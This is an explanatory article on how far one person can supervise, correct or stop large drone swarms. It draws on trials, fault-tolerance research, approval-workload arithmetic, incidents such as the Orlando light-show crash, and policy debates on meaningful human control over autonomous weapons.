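Keeping a hundred drones in the air with 15-minute batteries would take 400 battery changes an hour, or one every 9 seconds. With the 7-minute battery of a Crazyflie, it would take about 860 an hour. Northrop Grumman's team tested a trailer that stored, charged and launched drones automatically, but its two launch pads would have been a bottleneck for a large group taking off together.

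Printed tags made recognition easier than it would be in a real search. Adams and colleagues expect that more recognition errors could increase the commander's workload. They had tried live video in earlier exercises, but the images were poor, radio capacity was limited and the vehicles often lost contact. Commanders therefore worked mainly with icons showing what the software had recognised, and had little chance to check whether it was right.

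The commanders depended on vehicles that could navigate and plan routes on their own, which is much harder for a drone with less than 100 mW for computing. If nano drones needed help more often, the commander would have to go back to handling them one by one. Their small size alone would not necessarily add work, since a drone's icon looks the same whatever the drone weighs.

In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams defends the result by saying that the commanders chose plays and made small adjustments, like a quarterback, rather than driving each vehicle, and that overload lasted "just for a few minutes at a time". This is a good defence of group supervision, but it also implies that one person could not have controlled the vehicles individually. A few minutes of overload may be harmless while the vehicles can operate on their own,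 but not when drones are falling. The article also mentions up to 250 vehicles deployed at once, some of which must have been simulated because the team had only 183 real ones.

### Trials since OFFSET

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) and *GURU* both cite the Fort Campbell results, and *GURU* notes the repeated overload. *GURU* also describes CODE, a smaller DARPA programme in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in tests without communications or satellite positioning.

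Several newer demonstrations have used fewer drones. Gosselin-Malo's *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (2025) describes a video of ten Swedish military quadcopters sending footage to troops on the ground. The Russian state outlet Vesti summarised a report in The Times in *Рои автономных дронов с ИИ способны в ближайшее время стать массовым оружием* (2026). According to that summary, at least six European defence companies have tested systems that let one person control 18 drones, American contractors have demonstrated networks of more than 100 vehicles, and the Pentagon is working towards 500.

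Other projects aim to let a single operator control a swarm. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports that the French company Thales has begun flight trials of one such system. In November 2026, the Pentagon announced software that would let one person control a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, according to *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

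A trial with more drones would not by itself show how much one person can supervise. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports a Chinese state research institute's warning that "hundreds of drones flying together" can look impressive without being effective in combat. A 500-drone trial would improve on OFFSET's evidence only if the operator had not helped build the system and the organisers published how many drones were moving at once, how many other staff took part and how often the operator had to deal with a single drone.

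## Why is it hard to watch, correct or stop one drone in a swarm?

Suppose a hundred drones are searching a forest and one of them has a worn motor. It can hover but can't move forward against the wind. Its radio still works, so it keeps broadcasting its claim to a patch of forest, and no other drone searches there. The operator has to notice this drone, work out what is wrong, get a command to it and predict how the other ninety-nine will react. A pilot flying a single drone would feel the problem through the controls within seconds and have no other drones to consider.

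### Noticing the fault

William Hunt and colleagues tested how well people keep track of individual drones in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. In two studies, 34 people watched seven-second clips of a simulated flock whose drones came in four colours. One drone vanished a few seconds into each clip. At the end, the viewers named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

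In the first study, 16 people saw flocks of 4 to 20 drones, and the size changed by at most two drones from one clip to the next. These changes had little effect on accuracy, but they affected how hard the task felt. A flock tended to feel as hard or easier when the previous one had been slightly smaller, and as hard or harder when the previous one had been slightly larger, as if some of the earlier strain remained.

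The second study used flocks of 8 to 24 drones, 18 new participants and larger changes in flock size. Changes of four drones had much the same effect on workload as changes of two. With changes of eight, the effect on workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after every increase and rose after every decrease. Hunt and colleagues suspect that a big change makes people mentally start over.

These results are rough. Each comparison in the first study is based on about 64 answers, so a difference of a few percentage points could be chance. The participants came from an online panel and knew that a drone would vanish in every clip. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could often flag a real failure and most monitoring can be automated. They expect operators to spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new kinds of problem.

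Real faults are rare for each drone but common for a large swarm. If each drone independently has a probability p of developing a fault during a flight, the chance of at least one fault among n drones is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each drone has a one in a thousand chance of a fault on any flight, the chance of at least one fault in the swarm is about 1 per cent for ten drones, 10 per cent for a hundred and 63 per cent for a thousand. Someone who flies one drone once a day would see a fault about every three years, and someone who flies a thousand would see about one a day.

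An operator who has watched a swarm work well for a long time is also poorly prepared to notice a failure. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a survey by Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018), warns that people are less likely to detect a failure in automation that has been consistently reliable.

The formula assumes that faults are independent, which is often wrong. If each drone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault, the chance of ten or more independent faults among a thousand drones is under one in a million. Yet 89 drones came down together in Sydney, probably because radio interference affected many at once. An operator therefore needs to prepare both for one drone failing alone and for dozens failing in the same minute.

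### Finding out what is wrong

A large swarm is easier to follow as a summary than as a hundred moving dots. A heat map, for example, colours each part of the area by how many drones it contains. In *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed 100 people two 35-second videos of 50 drones, one with dots and one with a heat map, and asked which they would prefer for various purposes.

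| Purpose | Prefer single drones | Prefer heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a larger swarm | 21 | 79 |
| Working under time pressure | 28 | 72 |
| Showing movement and coverage | 31 | 69 |
| Detecting errors | 74 | 26 |

The participants only gave opinions and did not have to find errors, but their preference makes sense. The colour of a square on the map shows only how many drones it contains, so a square with four drones looks the same whether all four are searching or one is stuck. It doesn't show which drone is stuck, its battery level or its last command.

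Divband Soorati and colleagues also designed a different summary, a "confidence map", in which certainty about each place fades until a drone visits it again. The area assigned to the stuck drone would gradually show up as uncertain, so the operator would know that something was wrong there, but not which drone was responsible or why.

A heat map can still be the better main display. Ahlskog and colleagues (2024) found that an interface guided by one reduced people's mental load and increased their trust in search-and-rescue scenarios. But added trust helps only when the display is reliable for the task, and a map of averages is a poor guide to whether one particular drone is healthy.

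The same behaviour can have several causes that call for different responses. A hovering drone may be waiting for a clear route, relaying messages for others, or unable to move, and the operator should replace it only in the last case. Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still need access to individual drones to diagnose faults.

Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, argue that information about each robot would overwhelm the operator, and that limited radio capacity would probably prevent the robots from sending all of it. They propose a display that shows the state of the whole group, with software that looks for patterns in the losses. If many robots that leave in one direction fail to return, the software warns the operator that something there may be dangerous.

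A sensible compromise is to show the operator a summary of the swarm and fetch one drone's details on request. This uses little radio capacity, but the operator has to know which drone to ask about, which in the forest means finding the icon of one hovering drone among a hundred.

### Getting a command through

The operator then has to select the drone, and this kind of work overloaded commanders at Fort Campbell. Some swarms don't let the operator select a drone at all. In the system that Divband Soorati and colleagues designed, the operator edits a map that attracts drones to some areas and repels them from others. Drones pass the edited map to each other when they meet, and nobody can tell an individual drone where to go.

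Crandall and colleagues deliberately weaken the operator's influence. Their simulated robots look for a new base, like honeybees looking for a nest, and an operator can place markers that attract or repel them. Each robot has some chance of ignoring a marker, and the markers expire. These limits prevent a distracted or mistaken operator from trapping the whole swarm in a bad place. The researchers hypothesize that a swarm tolerates faults less well as the operator's influence grows, but they had not measured this.

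Optional commands make sense for suggesting where to search, since a drone that ignores the suggestion may find something better, but an emergency stop has to be mandatory. A swarm can use both kinds of command, provided that every drone gives stop commands priority and the operator can address them to a single drone.

A command sent to one drone may not arrive. A drone whose transmitter works but whose receiver has failed will still appear on the operator's screen but won't respond. If the link runs through other drones, they must also be in the right places for the command to get through.

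"Stop" is also ambiguous for an aircraft, which can hover until its battery runs out, land on whatever is below, or switch off its motors and fall. Falling is less dangerous when the drone is small. Ignoring air resistance, a 27 g Crazyflie that falls 30 metres hits the ground with about 8 joules of energy, while a one-kilogram drone hits it with about 290. Switching off a nano drone may therefore be the safest option, but switching off a larger one over a crowd could kill someone.

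If the operator sends the stuck drone home and the swarm divides tasks by auction, another drone should take over the abandoned patch. But an operator who has already sent a replacement manually may end up with two drones in the same place and a gap somewhere else. If the recalled drone was also relaying messages, the drones beyond it may lose contact. And if the operator orders it to stop without cancelling its claim to the patch, no drone will search there.

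### When a stuck robot holds back the rest

Leaving a faulty drone in place can be worse, because its neighbours may react to it as if it were working properly. Under a simple alignment rule, each drone corrects half the difference between its own velocity and a neighbour's, so a drone flying at 5 metres a second would slow by 2.5 metres a second in response to one motionless neighbour.

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), Bjerknes and Winfield tested ten small wheeled robots that had to stay together and move towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could sense whether the beacon's light reached it, but not the beacon's direction. Robots in the light kept slightly more distance from their neighbours than robots shaded by others. This difference moved the whole group towards the beacon, which required at least five working robots.

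The researchers then disabled some robots. The others went around a completely dead robot as an obstacle, but a robot whose motors alone had failed kept sending the signals that drew the others towards it, so it held the group back. The table shows how long the group took, on average over ten runs, to leave the failed robots behind.

| Failure | Time to get away |
|---|---|
| No slowdown (for comparison) | 328 s |
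| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with failed motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots with failed motors only | 1,279 s |

With two partial failures, the group reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs. Even in those six runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

One might expect a larger swarm to cope better because it has more spares. If a task needs only one working robot, and each fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N robots survives is 1 − pᴺ, which rises with every robot added. But a task that needs many robots working together requires a different formula. If the swarm needs at least k of its N robots, its reliability is:

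sum, from i = k to N, of C(N, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

Here q is the chance that one robot is still working after a given time, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. Bjerknes and Winfield calculated q from an average of eight hours between failures, which came from a two-year record of 13 other robots. They assumed, based on their own trials, that the swarm could tolerate failures in a tenth of its robots.

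The swarm has to leave one failed robot behind before too many others fail. Larger groups take longer to do so because they are wider and move more slowly. Width grows with √N and speed falls with √N, so the time needed grows in proportion to N. With 879 seconds for ten robots, it comes to 87.9 seconds per robot. Putting these values into the formula gives:

| Robots | Time to get away | Expected failures in that time | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
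|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 min | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 min | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 146 min | 26 | 10 | close to 0 |

In this model, the expected number of failures grows roughly with N², where N is the number of robots, because a larger swarm has more robots and each has more time to fail. The number of failures the swarm can tolerate grows only with N, so the expected failures exceed it at about 35 robots. More reliable robots would raise this limit but not remove it. If each robot went 24 hours between failures instead of eight, a swarm of 70 would be about as reliable as a swarm of 20 of the original robots.

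The exact numbers don't apply to drones. The robots moved about 12 cm a minute, the trials used at most ten of them, and every failure in the model is of the worst kind. A quadcopter whose motor fails completely will usually fall out of the group instead of holding it in place. Drones that search separate rooms also don't need one another to make progress, so if one gets stuck, the swarm loses little more than that drone's work.

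The risk remains for drones that fly as a flock or adjust to one another's positions. Adding more drones doesn't remove it, as Millard (2016) also notes in a doctoral thesis on partial failures. Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that swarms need something like an immune response, in which healthy robots detect faulty ones and limit the damage. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2024) applies the comparison quite literally, using a model of an antibody population.

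### Why the rules don't reveal the pattern

Even an operator who knows every rule a drone follows may be unable to predict what the group will do. *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups* (Couzin, Krause and colleagues, 2002) showed this with a computer model of fish schools and bird flocks. The simulated animals follow the three flocking rules at different distances. Separation applies within 1 unit and takes priority, alignment applies in a middle zone, and cohesion applies beyond it.

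The researchers gradually changed the outer edge of the alignment zone in a group of 100 and kept everything else fixed. With the edge near 1 unit, the animals hardly aligned at all and formed a loose, disordered swarm. As the edge approached 1.5 units, they began to circle around an empty centre. Beyond about 2.5 units, the ring broke up and the group travelled in one direction. The group switched suddenly between these patterns, even though the edge moved smoothly.

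When the researchers reduced the setting again, the group kept travelling in one direction until the edge fell below 1.5 units, then became a loose swarm without forming the ring. At a setting of 2, the same animals with the same rules could therefore be circling or travelling, depending on what they had been doing before. They had no memory of this history, which was stored only in their current positions and headings.

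If drones behaved like this, an operator could not rely on restoring the old setting to undo a change. Raising the setting from 2 to 3 would turn a ring into a travelling flock, but returning it to 2 would leave the flock travelling. Removing faulty drones could also change the formation, because Couzin and colleagues found that smaller groups formed the ring and the looser kind of travelling flock over a narrower range of settings.

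Differences in speed can have similar effects. *The evolution of distributed sensing and collective computation in animal populations* cites evidence that small changes in individuals' behavior, including their speed, can suddenly change the state of a whole group. A few drones slowed by worn motors might have the same effect on a swarm, although the thresholds for fish may not apply to quadcopters.

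Drone designers have some advantages over biologists. They can give the drones a destination, choose settings well away from any sudden change, and simulate thousands of flights in advance. But simulations cover only the faults that someone thought to include. An operator who corrects a drone during a real flight may create a situation that no one has tried. Because of neglect benevolence, the operator may also have to wait before judging whether the correction worked.

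### What the safeguards can guarantee

Designers can add safeguards that limit the damage from a fault even if no one understands it in time. Most of these run on each drone, so they work as well for a thousand drones as for one. Each safeguard protects against only some faults and depends on equipment that can itself fail.

A geofence is a geographic boundary stored on the drone. The drone compares its position with the boundary and turns back, lands or shuts down if it crosses. This needs no operator, but the boundary and the drone's position estimate must be correct. A drone whose position estimate is off by 10 metres can be 10 metres outside the boundary while registering as inside. A drone flying at 6 metres a second and braking at 3 metres per second squared also travels another 6 metres before it stops, so the boundary has to be well short of anything it protects.

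At the Orlando light show, the rotation error had moved the geofence too close to the audience. According to the NTSB, the operator had also set the fence to 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre, which further reduced the safety area. All 500 drones were flying the same misconfigured show, so their number provided no backup. In September 2026, the NTSB concluded that several preventable errors before and during the show had led to the crash (FOX 35 Orlando, *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash*, 2026). The injured seven-year-old boy needed open-heart surgery.

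A time limit makes a drone land after a set period, and a simple onboard clock can enforce it without radio or satellite signals. But it does little to restrict what the drone does before then, and at 5 metres a second a drone can travel 2.1 kilometres in seven minutes. Putting time limits on commands, as Crandall and colleagues do with their markers, is more useful because an outdated order expires even if the operator has forgotten it or lost contact.

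Many drones can also land when they lose a signal they depend on. This limits how far a drone flies without supervision or a reliable position, but the ground below may not be safe. In the Sydney failure, the drones were over the harbour and nobody was hurt, but the same response over a motorway could have been disastrous. In *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue that an autonomous aircraft has to identify possible landing places, judge which is least risky and reach it, perhaps while damaged. A nano drone's camera and processor could do very little of this. Landing on loss of signal also makes a swarm easy to bring down, because an attacker who jams one signal could make every drone land.

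Automatic fault detection can help operators notice a failed drone. The simplest version flags any drone that stops sending messages. It would catch a drone that vanished but miss the one stuck over the forest, which is still transmitting. To catch that one, software has to compare the drone's movement with its commands and detect that it should have flown 50 metres but hasn't moved. Neighbouring drones can make similar comparisons. In Millard's method, for example, robots use internal models to detect faults in one another.

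Software can detect some faults before they do harm. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) applies predictive maintenance to swarms, treating gradual wear before it becomes a failure. In almost all the cases tested, this worked at least as well as waiting for the failure. The warning must still come early enough for the robot to reach a safe place. Faults that come and go are harder to detect, because a drone may work perfectly whenever someone checks it. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) studies this problem.

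False alarms also become a serious burden in large swarms. Suppose a thousand drones have one real fault per flight on average, and a detector catches nearly all real faults but wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy drones. The operator would get about eleven alarms per flight, ten of them false. Checking them at 30 seconds each would take five and a half minutes of a Crazyflie's seven-minute flight. To avoid these checks, the designers could let every flagged drone land without asking, which would move another decision from the operator to the drones. Each flight would then lose about 1 per cent of its healthy drones, which may be acceptable when drones are cheap.

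Detectors that look for one odd drone can also miss an error that all the drones share. Before the Orlando show, the crew rebooted the fleet and removed the only two drones whose systems did not all show green. The checks confirmed that the drones were ready to fly, but not that they had the final flight paths. After the accident, the company proposed that a chief pilot or second-in-command verify the necessary steps before every show.

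As a last resort, the operator can recall the whole swarm. One broadcast can do this however many drones there are, without the operator having to identify the faulty one. But a fault in one drone then ends the work of all the others.

Some drones may also miss a message. If each of a thousand drones has a 99 per cent chance of receiving it, about ten will not. Sending it three times would cut the expected number of drones that miss every broadcast to 0.001 if the losses were independent, but a drone behind a hill may miss all three. A recall therefore works best when the drones also land by themselves after a period without contact.

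Recalling every drone can itself be dangerous, because a thousand drones leave their planned paths at once and converge on the same landing area. The Orlando pilot let the show continue because of the steps needed to pause it and the paths the drones were flying, and the rest landed without further incident. A scripted show can be recalled safely only if its designers have planned collision-free routes home from every point in the flight. A swarm that chooses its own paths has no planned routes, so its drones must be able to avoid one another, including any that no longer respond, all the way to the ground.

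## Can people still approve a swarm's gravest decisions?

Recalling a swarm limits the harm after something has gone wrong, while requiring a person's approval before a drone acts is supposed to prevent it. Nobody could approve every turn and change of height, and there is little reason to try. But some decisions can injure people or break the law, such as how a police drone responds to someone who resembles a suspect, or how an armed drone responds to something that resembles a target.

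Even unarmed swarms can involve grave decisions. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, a study of European military research, Verbruggen (2019) warns that a surveillance swarm that strays across a border could look like an attack, because the other side can't easily tell whether the drones are armed.

People may still be able to approve a swarm's gravest decisions, because these are far rarer than flight corrections. Whether they can depends on how often the drones request approval, how long it takes to consider each request properly and how many people are available to do so.

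### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose 500 drones are searching a city, and each sends a report that needs a human decision every ten minutes. Together they send 50 reports a minute. If a reviewer needs 15 seconds for each, the number of reviewers is:

500 drones × 15 seconds / 600 seconds = 12.5

Those 12.5 people would have no time to rest. With 20 minutes off in every hour, the job would take 19 people.

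Reports also don't arrive evenly. Thirteen reviewers could keep up on average, but if reports came at random and varied in difficulty, the average wait for a review would be about 25 seconds, by standard queueing theory. With 16 reviewers, it would be about one second. A person on foot can walk more than 50 metres during 40 seconds of waiting and review, so a reviewer may approve an action based on an outdated image.

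Fifteen seconds is also very little time for a grave decision. If a reviewer needs two minutes to check a second image and find out who uses a building, 500 drones require 100 reviewers, which is expensive but still only one person for every five drones.

### What a filter decides

The obvious way to save labour is to let software discard most of the reports. The 500 drones send 3,000 reports an hour. Suppose 30 of these show what the operators are looking for. A loose filter might pass on 90 per cent of the real sightings and 10 per cent of the other reports, while a strict one might pass on 70 per cent of the real sightings and 1 per cent of the others.

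| | No filter | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to review per hour | 3,000 | 324 | 51 |
| Reviewers needed at 15 seconds each | 12.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Real sightings that no person sees | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The strict filter lets one person do the work with plenty of time for each report. But the software then makes nearly all of the decisions, and the person who sets its threshold decides in advance how many real sightings to lose. Checking a sample of the discarded reports would hardly help. With the loose filter, a reviewer who checked one in twenty would spend over half of every hour on them and find a missed sighting about once every seven hours.

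How much this matters depends on the task. In a rescue, discarding a report could mean that nobody finds a victim. In an attack, it normally means that a drone doesn't strike, which is the safer mistake. But the filter may also discard evidence against a strike. If it passes on only images of military vehicles, the reviewer may never see the picture of children entering the building next door.

### Approving under pressure

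A person who presses "approve" may not have judged the decision. In a 2019 working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts that discusses autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that keeping a person on the loop is "not a panacea", for three reasons. Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Operators may know too little about the situation to challenge the machine. Acting through a machine also creates a "moral buffer" that makes people feel less responsible for the result.

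Verbruggen adds that people who only supervise can become bored and stop paying attention. When an emergency forces them to take over, they make rushed decisions unless they have time to understand it. Some also trust machines too little, so telling reviewers to be more suspicious would not solve the whole problem.

The design of the controls also matters. Verbruggen compares two American air-defence systems. With Aegis, which protects ships, commanders write specific limits for each mission, and someone must insert a physical key before a missile can be fired. Patriot operators choose from preprogrammed modes, so they have less freedom to adapt the system to the mission. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet by mistake, killing three people. The system had classified the jets as missiles, and the crews had very little time to question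 the classification.

Approval also fails if the reviewer's information is wrong. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the 2026 war with Iran, reportedly because outdated data labelled it as a military site. A reviewer who only confirms that a building is on the target list can't discover that the list is out of date. An AI model reportedly helped American forces organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show that AI chose the school or that the pace caused the mistake.

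Suppose software proposes 100 targets and five of them are wrong. One wrongful attack goes ahead if the reviewer catches four of the five, but four go ahead if the reviewer is hurried and catches only one. A person approved every attack in both cases, so counting approvals doesn't measure the quality of control. An armed force could measure it better by planting false targets in exercises and counting how many its reviewers reject.

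### How much control is enough?

Much of the debate concerns "meaningful human control", the idea that people must understand a weapon well enough, and have enough time and power over it, to be answerable for what it does. Verbruggen finds that even its supporters disagree about what it requires. Some use it to describe whether a person is in, on or out of the loop, and others to specify the stages of an attack at which a person can intervene. Lawyers can treat it as a way of keeping someone legally responsible, and engineers as a design principle. Russia has called the concept politicising, and the United States has called it divisive.

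The strictest common demand is that a person approve each use of force. Verbruggen quotes an adviser on a proposed European project to simulate swarms attacking air defences, who considered "a human in the loop for pulling the trigger" a prerequisite but admitted to "a lot of uncertainty". Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that removing people from these decisions makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war.

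Others would let people set limits before the drones leave. In 2021, the Red Cross called on governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene. SIPRI (2020), a report by the Stockholm peace research institute and the Red Cross, is mainly about how people can keep their role in decisions to use force "in specific attacks", so a general order to fight would not be enough.

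Limits on time and area have to be set together. Suppose a commander checks that a square kilometre contains no civilians and permits attacks there for ten minutes. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about 840 metres in that time, enough to get from outside the boundary to the centre of the square. In one minute, they would get only about 84 metres inside. Limits set in advance protect civilians much better when they permit attacks only for a short time, or when civilians can't enter the area.

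Some critics doubt that large armed swarms can meet any adequate standard. *Swarms* (2019), a discussion paper from the British campaign group Article 36, reports fears that "essentially unlimited numbers" of armed mini-drones could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction". This objection partly concerns the amount of harm, so it would apply even if a person approved every target. Verbruggen's technical survey supports a different objection. Some researchers doubt that an operator could reliably stop a swarm whose group behaviour emerges from each drone's local reactions, and testing drones individually can't prove how the group will behave.

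Verbruggen argues that governments should treat swarms as platforms, like aircraft, instead of as munitions, like shells. A swarm can do many more things after launch than a shell can, so it needs some control after launch too. On this view, limits set in advance would not be enough, but Verbruggen doesn't conclude that control is impossible. A label such as "semi-autonomous" is also inadequate, because a person may choose the target while the drones decide among themselves how to attack it.

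*The Advent of Robotic Swarms Will Further Complicate Multilateral Negotiations* (2020), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, says swarms could challenge the already controversial idea of meaningful human control. Another UNIDIR paper that year described military swarms as not yet operational and the technology as "rather brittle". In *Swarm Robotics* (2020), Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recommend that diplomats study how people would actually command swarms.

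The method of coordination affects where a person can intervene. If a central program assigns the tasks, a person can check the assignments before the drones act. In an auction, a person can approve the winning bids. A flock has no single plan to approve, because its movement results from many small reactions. But even in a flock, using a weapon is a separate act by a particular drone, and designers can make that drone wait for permission.

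### A target inside a human-drawn area

A Swedish demonstration shows how people can set limits in advance. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported in September that a drone had chosen its own target but relied on a map drawn by people. According to InternetUA's summary of the report, the test took place in January 2026 on a snow-covered range. The drone, made by BAE Systems and running software from Scaleout, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and attacked it.

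In the test, people defined the mission, set its limits and pressed the start button, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene. Someone who requires human approval of each target would say the decisive human choice was missing, because no person selected the vehicle as a target. Others who accept prior limits could say people made the important choices when they decided where the drone could attack and what it should look for. The test can't settle this dispute, partly because it is easier to keep civilians away from a military range than from almost anywhere else.

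The test involved a single drone, so the operators' reason for delegating the choice of target was not that they had too many aircraft to supervise. They had a working radio link throughout the test and the spare pilot, so they could have made the drone wait for approval. They aimed to show that it could do without a link, which would be useful against jamming. Delegating the choice of target is also older than drone swarms. According to the summary, Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters on its own.

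### Do large numbers rule out a human decision?

Nobody can steer 500 drones individually, so the drones must fly themselves. That doesn't mean they must also decide when to use force, because flying requires many corrections a second, while force may require one decision an hour, or none.

An operator can withhold permission for a whole class of actions with one order. Giving the order "Search this area, but attack nothing" takes the same effort for 500 drones as for five. The drones can then choose their own routes and avoid one another while their weapons stay locked, even if they lose their radio link.

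Commanders can also arm fewer drones. If 20 of the 500 carry weapons and each requests permission once every ten minutes, reviewers get two requests a minute. Handling them takes half of one person's time at 15 seconds each, or four people at two minutes each. The other 480 drones can send reviewers images from different angles, so in this case a larger swarm could help them decide rather than overwhelm them.

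Requiring human approval slows the swarm. One person who spends two minutes on each decision can make 30 an hour. If the swarm finds 120 possible targets an hour, three-quarters of them will have to wait, and some will move or disappear. An armed force could hire more reviewers, accept the missed targets or give the decision to the machines. Having more drones makes this trade-off harsher, but it doesn't determine which option the force chooses.

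A stronger argument for delegation is that some events happen too fast for any person to respond. If a missile will hit a ship in ten seconds, a two-minute review is useless, even if the ship has only one defensive weapon. The argument is strongest for defence against incoming objects where few civilians are likely to be present. It is much weaker for a swarm searching a town, where the drones can usually wait without anyone being hurt. A fast opponent could still put pressure on commanders to stop waiting, particularly if it has delegated its own decisions.

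With group orders, a commander could approve one "attack" that covers fifty targets and truthfully say that a person had approved it. The commander at Fort Campbell sent out nearly sixty vehicles with one tactic. That worked well for reconnaissance because a mistaken route was easy to correct, but a mistaken attack is much harder to correct. Anyone who promises human approval therefore has to specify whether a person will approve each target, each attack or only the whole mission.

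Verbruggen also points out that a library of ready-made tactics reflects its designers' intentions more than the operator's. If the available tactics are "attack everything in this area" and "return", an operator who wants to attack one vehicle and spare another can't express that decision, however much time they have.

### American military policy

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This could mean that a person approves each target, or that a commander decides to launch a weapon within set limits.

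Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. It requires steps such as reviews by senior officials, but Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon can waive these reviews "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive is unclear about what level of judgment is appropriate and who decides. The Department of Defense also exempts unarmed platforms, so a reconnaissance swarm can fall outside the directive even though its reports may lead a weapon to a target.

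In June 2026, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That statement goes further than the directive's wording but, like Roper's assurance about Perdix, doesn't specify which decisions it covers. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

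The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September 2026, to update the 2023 directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, and its leaders have set near-term deadlines for that work in an internal memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

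Congress could make the requirements more specific. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill that would require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, give operators adequate data, and keep records of how they selected targets. These requirements are easier to test than "appropriate" judgment because an inspector can check whether a stop command exists and how long it takes to reach every drone. But the bill would not by itself ensure that a supervisor of 500 drones had enough time to use the command.

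### The talks in Geneva

The laws of war already apply to swarms, so armed forces that use them must distinguish civilians from military targets and take precautions before attacking. Verbruggen argues that precautions are harder with swarms because their simple sensors and poor radio links make it difficult to check whether a situation has changed since launch. States must also review the legality of new weapons during development, although many lack good procedures for this.

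No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons yet. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under the CCW pledged to work on new rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the result "disappointing", though it "could have been much worse".

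Reports of the decision differ in how hopeful they sound. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presents it as a path towards an international agreement. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that the convention's 128 member states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Both descriptions are accurate, because the countries agreed to develop rules but left open whether those rules would be binding.

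For swarms, the wording of those rules will matter as much as their legal force. If people had to approve each target, a large armed swarm could not attack as fast. A rule that only required people to set limits in advance might permit the same swarm to attack hundreds of targets after one decision, unless the rule also capped the number of targets. Verbruggen noted in 2019 that diplomats had mentioned swarms only in passing, and recommended that they discuss swarms specifically.

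### One pilot, one drone

Civil law takes the opposite approach and limits how many aircraft a person may fly. In the United States, section 107.35 of the aviation rules sets the limit at one drone at a time. The limit also covers the observers who help a pilot watch the drone, and it applies however well the drones fly themselves. Light shows and delivery fleets therefore need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

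Audronis and Abramovitz, in *A New Air Traffic Control*, argue that this makes multi-drone flights impractical for everyday business. They work for Tempest Droneworx, which makes software for controlling several drones, so they have a commercial interest in changing the rule. Their system gives each type of drone its own altitude range and sector, and sends a drone to its next waypoint only after checking where the others are. If the connection fails, all the drones stop in place and people land them.

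The company reports no collisions in its tests, which included a mapping flight with six drones. This is reasonable evidence that one person can safely supervise a handful with good software, but it doesn't show whether one person could supervise hundreds. In one test with two drones, the delay before a drone received its next waypoint grew from under a quarter of a second to nearly 25 seconds as the mission went on, because of how its flight software handled new waypoints. Such a delay is tolerable for drones hovering in an empty field but may not be in busy airspace.

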